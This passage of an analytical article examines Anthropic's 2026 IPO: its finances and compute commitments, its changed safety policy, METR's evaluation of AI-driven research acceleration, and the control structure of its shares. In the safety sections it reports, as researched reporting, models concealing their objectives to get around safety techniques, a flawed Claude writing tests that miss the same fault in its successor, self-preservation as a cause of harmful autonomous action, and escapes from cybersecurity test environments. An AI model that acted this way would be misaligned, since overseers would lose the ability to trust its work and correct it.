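Most of the net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Anthropic has to record these notes at their current value, which rises with the value of its shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion on a note that will convert into 1% of its shares. If the company's value then rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, the note is worth $3 billion. The company reports the $2 billion increase in what it owes as a loss, even though it has paid out no cash.

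The notes accounted for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss in the first half, and for most of the loss in the third quarter. The quarter's accounts break down roughly as follows:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Mainly cash? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +$17.0 billion | Yes |
| Computing and infrastructure | –$9.9 billion | Yes |
| Salaries and other running costs | –$4.6 billion | Yes |
| **Adjusted profit** | **+$2.5 billion** | |
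| Share-based pay and other excluded costs | –$1.1 billion | No |
| Matching employees' donations | –$2.0 billion | No |
| **Operating loss** | **–$0.6 billion** | |
| Convertible notes and other items outside operations | –$22.7 billion | No |
| **Net loss** | **–$23.3 billion** | |

The cash flow supports this reading, because operations brought in about $2.7 billion, close to the adjusted profit. Anthropic's net losses since the start of 2025 also can't all have been cash spending, because they add up to $146 billion, more than the $141 billion it had ever raised, and it still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

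The charge for the notes measures how cheaply the noteholders got their part of the company. But a fully diluted valuation already counts the shares they will receive, so a buyer who uses one and also subtracts the charge counts the same cost twice. Mowshowitz considered the notes effectively converted already. The charges stop once a note has turned into shares, because there is nothing left to revalue.

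### Computing costs grew faster than revenue

The operating loss is much smaller than the net loss but is a better reason for concern. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculated that computing costs rose 77% from the second quarter to the third, while revenue rose 47%. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion and computing costs by $4.3 billion, so about 80 cents of each additional dollar went to computing suppliers.

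This was largely because of the $5.0 billion of computing capacity the company bought at short notice. If computing had still cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion. It expects to replace the expensive capacity as its own leased data centres open.

The seller was probably SpaceX. It reported that an unnamed customer had paid it $5.028 billion in the third quarter, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors noted that the two sums nearly match, but that neither company's filing connects them.

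Campbell Hutcheson of the research group Epoch AI told Shao (2026), in *Anthropic's third quarter results*, that a developer may be right to pay extra for computing power because customers come to whoever reaches a new ability first. Tomasz Tunguz of the investment firm Theory Ventures put Anthropic's gross margin, which leaves out training costs, at a healthy 85%. That margin would be a good guide to future profits if Anthropic could one day train less, which would require its rivals to do the same.

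Prices were also falling. Nolan reported that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about $6.0 billion, still less than the $6.8 billion increase of the quarter before. The price cuts therefore explain less than half of the slowdown, and even less if Anthropic had also cut prices in the spring.

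Some of the revenue may not last. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion for the first nine months. Anthropic did not break the figure down by quarter, so it is unclear whether removing these customers slowed growth in the third quarter or whether most of the effect is still to come.

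But Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were now spending nine times as much. About 250 of them had each spent more than $10 million in twelve months.

### $900.9 billion of commitments

The October filing left the total of Anthropic's purchase commitments blank, so reporters worked out their own. Tully (2026) calculated $441 billion in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Forlini (2026) calculated up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Mowshowitz estimated $800 billion. All three figures were too low. Anthropic reported commitments of $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, nearly all for computing and the infrastructure behind it.

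Anthropic's compute payments are spread over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives $451.6 billion through 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Almost all of the other $449.3 billion is due between 2031 and 2045.

The contract details below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

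| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for any capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
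| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others, for Google's TPU chips | $125–150 billion (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery, price and other conditions |

Anthropic owes the minimum sums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use the capacity. An earlier press report put the Google commitment at $200 billion over five years, but Zinner could not tell whether the report referred to the same contracts. Anthropic left the estimate for the TPU chips out of its total, so its bills could be well above $900.9 billion.

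About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion reported on 2 November was less certain, because either someone could already terminate the contract or the supplier first had to find financing, buildings or permits. The remaining $682 billion was firm, at least for the time being. For example, $34.9 billion of the less certain amount is part of a commitment to Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, and lapses if Lambda can't lease its site. This flexibility helps little at first, because only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by September 2027.

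SpaceX can also end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. At full delivery, its capacity would cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, almost as much as Anthropic was spending on all its computing in the third quarter. Anthropic therefore depends heavily on SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer and could take this capacity away in the spring of 2027, before much of the replacement is ready.

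The leases add another risk. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun by the end of June, but had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in six months. Its chip leases run for five years, while some of its power contracts run for 20. If demand disappoints, Anthropic can give up the chips when those leases end but will still have to pay for the electricity.

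### Could Anthropic pay?

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasted these fixed bills with customers who can leave at any time. Dario Amodei had acknowledged the danger in December 2025, saying the company had to order capacity years before it knew what revenue would follow. He said it planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which by his estimate left about a one-in-ten chance of even lower growth. These comments came before Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google and Amazon, so the margin of safety may have changed.

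Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed the IPO, selling 1,127 million shares at $83 each for $93.5 billion. The $81.3 billion widely reported at first left out 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Including the $26 billion private placement and excluding the existing shareholders' portion of the proceeds, Anthropic received roughly $117 billion before fees. Added to what it held in September, that makes about $249 billion.

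If Anthropic continued at the third quarter's pace with no further growth in revenue, it would take in about $68 billion a year and spend about $18 billion on cash costs other than computing. That would leave $50 billion a year, or $211 billion by the end of 2030. Together with the $249 billion, it would have $460 billion to pay commitments of $452 billion.

So Anthropic could just about pay its bills until 2031 without any growth, if the TPU purchases fell through and it paid little tax. This makes Matt Scherer's warning of a collapse less convincing for the next few years. Anthropic would run out of money soon only if its revenue fell or it signed many more contracts. But shareholders would do terribly without growth, because the company would have spent all its cash and still owe $449 billion. The commitments are therefore a much greater danger to the share price than to Anthropic's survival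 in the short term.

Revenue would also need to grow fast just to keep computing from taking a larger share of it. The computing commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. To keep that at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its third-quarter pace. It had already stopped earning an operating profit with computing at 58%.

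### Suppliers who are also shareholders and customers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, own shares in it, use Claude in their products and resell it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces. Elizabeth Warren had asked how much of Anthropic's growth came from customers without such ties, and the prospectus contains only part of the answer.

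The marketplace revenue is less circular than it looks, because the final buyers' money doesn't come from the cloud companies. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue, or $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. If Anthropic counted the three cloud companies as the customers for everything sold through their marketplaces, those three alone would account for nearly half, so it must be counting the final buyers instead.

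The revenue that deserves suspicion comes from shareholders' purchases for their own use. Microsoft, for example, is a shareholder and owns GitHub Copilot, which was one of Anthropic's two largest sources of revenue in 2025. If, pessimistically, all five of the largest customers had financial ties to Anthropic and a buyer ignored their spending, a price of $1.5 trillion would be about 30 times annualised revenue instead of 22. The difference would be serious, though three-quarters of the revenue would remain.

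Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic would cover less than a quarter of what it owes them. Google bought about $10.0 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March and promised up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion under an agreement signed in April and promised up to $15 billion more. Together these come to at most about $50 billion, while Anthropic owes the two companies at least $231 billion. Customers or other investors have to provide the rest.

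Amazon invests in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, so the investment works partly like a discount for a large customer. Google ties its money to revenue targets, so it could hold money back just when Anthropic needed it most. Anthropic also owes Amazon $6.2 billion in interest-free loans, which did not convert into shares because Amazon would have gone over its limit of 12% of the company. Amazon can recover this money by paying Anthropic less for other things.

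Suppliers also support Anthropic's borrowing. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of the lenders' losses on some deals if Anthropic or its partner Fluidstack stops paying. This makes the debt cheaper, since lenders trust Google more than a young company. It also means Google could lose money as a shareholder, a supplier and a guarantor at once.

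OpenAI depends even more on one partner. Cape Fear Advisors reported in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, which is also a shareholder. OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion that year, so Anthropic's finances in 2026 were much healthier.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The US government also poses a financial risk. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a disagreement over the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The designation can keep Anthropic's products out of defence work. A federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026),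 noted that a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Revenue kept growing during the case, so the direct cost has probably been modest. A broader ban would be far more dangerous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are defence contractors, and if the government made them choose between the Pentagon and Claude, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue would be at risk.

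### What a buyer at $1.5 trillion would need

A hypothetical buyer pays $1.5 trillion for all of Anthropic in autumn 2026 and wants to earn 10% a year for ten years. If Anthropic pays no dividends, the entire return must come from a higher share price.

1. At 10% a year, $1.5 trillion has to grow to about $3.9 trillion by 2036.
2. If investors then pay 25 times yearly profit after tax, a fairly generous multiple for a large and mature company, Anthropic must earn $156 billion after tax.
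3. With a tax rate of 21%, it must earn $197 billion before tax.
4. With an operating margin of 27%, it needs revenue of about $730 billion in 2036.

That is roughly what Amazon took in during 2025. To get there from the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would have to grow by about 27% a year for ten years. The margin matters just as much:

| Operating margin in 2036 | Revenue needed if the buyer pays $1.5 trillion | Revenue needed if the buyer pays $2 trillion |
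|---|---|---|
| 20% | $985 billion | $1,313 billion |
| 27% | $730 billion | $973 billion |
| 40% | $492 billion | $657 billion |

These figures are somewhat low, because Anthropic will keep giving new shares to its staff. If the number of shares rises by 2% a year, the revenue needed to support a $1.5 trillion price at a 27% margin is $890 billion instead of $730 billion.

The 27% margin comes from Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for valuing companies. Two days after Anthropic filed, Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, estimated its value at $1.48 trillion, with revenue approaching $1 trillion by 2036, 金融界 reported. His estimate is close to the doubting investors' $1.5 trillion, though he made it before Anthropic published its third-quarter accounts.

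He also gave a best case of $1.5 trillion in revenue for 2036 and a worst case of $200 billion. On the assumptions above, and with no new shares, a buyer at a $1.5 trillion valuation would earn about 18% a year in the best case and 13.5% if revenue reached $1 trillion. In the worst case, the buyer would lose almost 30% over ten years, and probably more, since investors would be unlikely to pay 25 times profit for such a disappointing company. To break even before inflation, the buyer would need Anthropic's revenue to reach $281 billion.

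Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, who studies IPOs, was more pessimistic. He told Shao that a valuation above $1.4 trillion requires a path to at least $100 billion a year in profit after tax, which only a handful of companies have ever earned. In the example, a buyer at $1.5 trillion who wants a return of 10% a year over five years instead of ten needs Anthropic to make a similar profit, $97 billion, in 2031. That would require revenue of about $450 billion at a 27% margin.

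Ritter's historical comparison is less convincing. Anthropic's revenue over the previous four quarters was $35.3 billion, so any price above about $1.41 trillion was more than 40 times revenue. Only 14 of the 4,110 IPOs between 1980 and 2024 were that expensive, and on average they returned less than the market. But 14 companies are a small sample, and a year's revenue is a poor measure for a company whose quarterly revenue had risen twelvefold in a year. A price of $1.5 trillion was 22 times annualised third-quarter revenue, which is still expensive but not comparable with 40 times revenue for a slow-growing company.

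The strongest case for a high price relies on revenue growth over the next year. Nolan reported in October that some investors expected the valuation to reach $2.4 trillion once trading began. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that if Anthropic kept growing at the third quarter's rate, it would take in $193.6 billion over the following four quarters. It would then need to grow by 16% a year for nine more years to reach $730 billion in annual revenue. Cape Fear Advisors also calculated a slower path, in which Anthropic would take in $81.7 billion over those four quarters and then need to grow by 27.5% a year to reach the same level.

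Mowshowitz thought growth had probably picked up again in the fourth quarter. He attributed the weak summer partly to Anthropic's models losing ground to OpenAI's, which a better model could reverse. Anthropic warned buyers not to expect revenue to keep growing "at comparable rates". Even on the fast path, the operating margin under standard accounting rules would have to rise from about –3% in the third quarter to 27% while Anthropic's computing bills more than doubled.

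## Whether the company's safeguards matched the risks it described

Levine's case for a pause depended on whether Anthropic could control what it was building. Buyers could use the company's accounts to judge its price, but not to answer that question. The best public evidence comes from the risk warnings in the prospectus, the history of Anthropic's safety policy, and a report that METR published two weeks before the listing.

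### The warnings in the prospectus

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risks took up 93 of the 335 pages in the October filing. SpaceX's risk section took up 38 pages. Mills (2026) showed in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's list had more than four times as many words as Meta's had. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ranked second in that comparison with 50,400 words, so the length of a risk section is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's work is.

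Anthropic followed its general warning about existential risk with more specific ones. Ortutay reported that the company said its models might improve faster than it could build safeguards. It also said more autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale", and Nolan noted that it named self-preservation as one possible cause. The company also warned that people might misuse the models for cyberattacks or in biology.

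Anthropic doubted that even the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe. If the damage exceeded what Anthropic and its insurers could pay, the victims would bear the rest, while shareholders could lose only what they had paid for their shares.

Companies have legal reasons to write such lists broadly, and their lawyers have little reason to remove a risk. Under the Securities Act, a company is liable to buyers if its prospectus misstates or omits something important, even if the mistake was honest. A 1995 law protects listed companies that make forecasts with proper warnings, but it does not cover IPOs. Courts offer some similar protection when the warnings are specific.

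The State of AI, a newsletter, argued that the prospectus still deserved more weight than Anthropic's earlier warnings, because the company could now be held liable for how it described the danger. Its earlier talk of existential risk, the newsletter said, had carried few consequences and had even helped to sell its brand. The argument is only half right, because companies can be held liable for understating a risk but rarely for overstating one. The prospectus therefore shows that Anthropic's managers could not rule out a catastrophe, but not how likely they thought it was. Amodei's public estimate is more useful for that. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, Nolan reported.

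The statements about the present are more informative than those about what might happen. US courts have let investors sue companies that described as a mere possibility something that had already occurred, so Anthropic's lawyers had to be careful about the difference. Nolan quotes two such statements:

- Claude writes "a large and growing share" of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research.
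- The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour.

Anthropic added that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline as a result. For example, if engineers ask Claude to help test its successor and Claude has a hidden fault, it might write tests that miss the same fault in the new model. The engineers would have a harder time noticing because they had written less of the code themselves. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and a typical engineer's daily output was about eight times what it was in 2024, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's June paper about AI building AI.

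Small versions of some of these dangers had already occurred at Anthropic. The company published an investigation of what it called "three real-world incidents" in its cybersecurity evaluations, and House Democrats asked in August about escapes from such tests. The false murder tip followed in September.

People have also got past Anthropic's controls. In April the company judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release and limited it to about forty companies. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model on the day Anthropic announced it. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. But safeguards that fail in a test environment or with a contractor might also fail when the model is more capable, and Anthropic expected much more capable models soon.

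Anthropic's statement that it might slow or stop development appears in a list of risk factors, where it serves as a warning to shareholders. The warning would make it harder for them to sue if the company gave up revenue for the sake of safety, but it does not commit Anthropic to slowing or stopping.

### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic had earlier made a stronger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy set thresholds for what a model could do, such as giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and matched each threshold with safeguards. If a model was about to cross a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause until they were, regardless of what its competitors did.

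In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful developers carried on and set the pace. The revised policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. In place of the firm rule, the company promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap of its safety goals, along with regular public reports on the risks from its models. It would still consider a delay if it led the field and thought the risk of a catastrophe was significant. This commitment would rarely force it to act, because a company roughly level with OpenAI can nearly always deny that it is in the lead.

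A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic had stopped and OpenAI and Google had not, the world would have had almost the same models a few months later, from companies Anthropic could no longer influence. But a promise to pause matters only when keeping it is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that moment approached. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies should need a much better reason to change such rules, "especially in response to a pending event", and should be willing to make some real sacrifices. He also thought Anthropic had so far made good decisions about which models to release.

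Since February, Anthropic has consistently said that it would slow down together with others. The slowdown it discussed in June was also conditional, as Tech Trenches pointed out. The statement in the prospectus should therefore not be read as a return to the 2023 promise.

The safeguards that remained in force mostly detected problems. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed automatic reviews of how staff used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, as well as checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring, and protection against theft of the models. Some of the monitoring took place after the event, so it could reveal a pattern of bad behaviour but not stop a fast attack. METR, an outside organisation, lists among its projects an attempt to find weaknesses in how Anthropic monitors its internal agents.

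### What METR could see and publish

Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators would instead review the material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators.

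Amodei had promised the access in September, and METR had been working inside the company since 12 August, nine weeks before Levine's letter. The letter therefore can't have caused the announcement, which came one day after it.

The terms were better than critics had feared in September. Six METR employees got company laptops, desks, and roughly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic encouraged its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic paid METR nothing, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Its funding comes from individuals, charities and public bodies. This largely answers Karpf's worry that the evaluators' pay would come from people with a stake in Anthropic.

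His other objection still stood, because Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked. The company also kept some control over what METR published:

| | Under the arrangement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| See | Internal tools, data on training and staffing, results for unreleased models | No unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves |
| Publish | Its own findings, without asking permission | Anthropic could remove non-public information |
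| Disclose about redactions | Whether Anthropic had made any, and whether important findings depended on them | Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content |

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR had the expertise, but nobody outside Anthropic could repeat its work on private data.

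### METR's assessment of 5 November

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

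The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines models' scores on many tests into a single number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The result depends on how one does the analysis:

| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
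| The same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 and did not choose between them. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison could understate its progress.

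Access to the scores of unreleased models helped raise this estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) explained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old speed. The unreleased models' scores made that argument much harder to defend, and outsiders could not have learned this from Anthropic's products.

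According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The 80% estimate is much less certain than the 1.9 figure, because METR could measure the scores but had to judge the cause.

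All of this concerns well-specified tasks, such as writing a program that either passes its tests or fails. There is no such test for choosing a promising line of research, and progress there may be slower. AP (2026) left out this limit when it summarised the finding, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The larger problem is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said its rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

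Someone who fears a race should take that reason seriously, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research would speed up the race. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a given redaction served. Mowshowitz noted that the redacted parts included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, on which any forecast for 2027 depends. He thought METR was hinting that the redacted evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

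A possible way around the problem is to show the full report to someone with no commercial use for it. Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena it. The Democrats will be able to do so from January 2027.

### The August risk report and the company's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which the company crosses if AI doubles the speed of progress. METR published a separate review of how Anthropic handled this threshold in its August risk report.

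In the public version of that report, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than a factor of two. METR also had access to the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using the private figures, METR calculated 1.97 for one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

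The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial given how uncertain all these estimates are, but it mattered because the threshold was exactly 2. Someone who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was clearly below the threshold, when its own staff thought the odds of being on the safe side were about even or somewhat better.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. These judgements are consistent because the threshold is an early warning that progress has become fast enough for next year's models to be potentially dangerous, even if this year's are not. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is also about the future, so it doesn't conflict with METR's view of the July models.

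Anthropic's position then changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, public risk report | Not yet met |
| 2 November | Anthropic, first amendment to the prospectus | "May imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR | The July models had plausibly crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic, technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
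| 10 November | Anthropic, second amendment to the prospectus | Met |
| 19 November | Anthropic | Shares begin trading |

Rijo found the wording of 2 November, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the later documents. The statement of 9 November concerns a single model, while that of 10 November rests on "what we expect from future models" and on the company's overall rate of progress, so the two are less contradictory than they look.

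METR's numbers may explain why Anthropic relied on expectations. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold. With the same 80% share, AI's effect would be about 1.2 times if overall progress were 1.3 times as fast, METR's lower plausible figure, and 2.6 times if it were 3 times as fast. So an honest reader of the same evidence could have placed Anthropic above or below the threshold. Mowshowitz reported that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but spoke for herself, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

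Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met nine days before its shares began trading, when a company might prefer to wait. Disclosure was also legally safer, since investors could later have sued if the company had said the threshold might be met while believing it already had been. According to Rijo, meeting the threshold triggered extra safety rules. It did not require Anthropic to slow down, and the company went on developing its models and selling its shares.

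Anthropic had a reasonable case that its safeguards were adequate for its summer models, and an outside evaluator agreed on the part it reviewed. But Anthropic said its alignment tests might become less reliable for the models it expected to build next. Its policy also had no firm stopping rule, and its models were progressing fast enough to have triggered the company's own warning.

### Whether delaying the IPO would reduce the risk

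People who wanted a delay had three reasons to think it might make AI safer: Anthropic would have less money to spend on stronger models, outsiders would have more time to examine the company, and critics could pressure it for longer.

Anthropic had enough cash to delay the IPO by a few months. Even if its revenue had stopped growing at the end of September, it could have paid the $70.7 billion of commitments due over the next year, along with its other running costs, and still had about $110 billion left. Private lenders were also willing to finance its growth. In June Apollo and Blackstone, two investment firms, completed a $35 billion debt package so that Anthropic could use more of Google's chips, according to a Bloomberg report that Memorandum relays. Suppliers had also signed about $900 billion of contracts with Anthropic while it was still private.

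The money from an IPO would matter more over several years. Lenders and suppliers presumably expected an IPO at some point, and they might have asked for tougher terms if Anthropic had called it off. With less cash, Anthropic would then have had to order less computing power.

This version is still plausible despite METR's finding on computing power. Computing power kept growing all along, and AI systems that do research need a great deal of it. Even if faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration, progress would probably slow if the growth stopped. The finding means only that limiting Anthropic's budget would be an indirect way to deal with AI that improves AI.

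Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting are better evidence of the value of scrutiny. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the answers too hard to calibrate. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that research would accelerate greatly well before AI could do all of it. By autumn the evaluators had far more data, and their remaining complaint was about the wording on the factor of two. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after they published that complaint.

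Outside review seems to have improved what Anthropic told the public, although the company had already written "imminently" before the review came out. The improvement did not require delaying the listing, as METR worked throughout the preparations for it. There is no sign that the review changed the pace of development.

In some ways the IPO produced the scrutiny. Anthropic used a securities filing to announce that it had met the threshold, and it was amending that filing because it wanted to sell shares. If it had withdrawn the prospectus in October, as a full answer to Levine might have required, it would have had no legal duty to update buyers in November. A delay after 10 November would have been more useful, because investors would have had more than nine days to consider the threshold, and Pallone, Lofgren and Raskin might have received the lists of incidents they had asked for by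 11 November.

The argument that a company eager to list will make concessions is mostly theoretical. Anthropic did try to appear safe that October. IT之家 reported that it devoted much of its investor presentation to safety. But it made its main concession, the evaluators, before any official had asked for a delay, and it does not appear to have adopted any safeguard because of the letters.

A delay with specific conditions might have achieved more. Officials could have asked Anthropic to show METR's unredacted evidence to a regulator, to let METR test the unreleased models directly, or to restore a firm rule for when it would stop. An outsider could have checked each one, and none would have taken years. Levine apparently set no conditions like these, and in October he could not have known how much Anthropic would redact.

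Competition limits what any of these measures could achieve. IT之家 reported that OpenAI had not announced a plan to bring in evaluators by 19 October, although Altman had praised Amodei's proposal in September. If a delay had slowed Anthropic alone, some of its customers and staff would have moved to companies that outsiders could examine less closely. Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors keep advancing, according to The State of AI. That pressure existed before the company had any public shareholders, and postponing the IPO would not have removed it.

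If a delay had slowed Anthropic, rivals might not have made up for all of the lost progress, because they were presumably already working about as fast as they could. But nobody has good evidence on the size of this effect, and it is doubtful that a delay would have slowed Anthropic, given how much money it had.

The speed of progress also affects how useful a delay could be. Mowshowitz reported that the writer Benjamin Todd had extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such a projection is risky, particularly without an analysis of bottlenecks. But if Todd is roughly right, a six-month delay from November 2026 would have covered much of the period when safeguards mattered most.

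The faster pace of development that METR estimated makes a delay more valuable if it comes with firm conditions and less valuable if it doesn't. If Anthropic had postponed the IPO for six months and kept developing at that pace, it would have made about as much progress as it used to make in a year. By May 2027 it would have needed safeguards for considerably stronger models than the ones Levine was worried about.

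## Who would control the company after the listing

Anthropic had no firm rule for when it would stop developing its models, so that decision would fall to whoever controlled the company. Under the prospectus, the seven founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would split control. People who bought shares in the IPO would get a claim on the company's future profits but almost no say in how it was run.

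### Five classes of shares

Anthropic described its structure as "novel" on the cover of the prospectus. It has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only one of them:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
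| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects the other three directors. The founders keep their 50.1% of that vote however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

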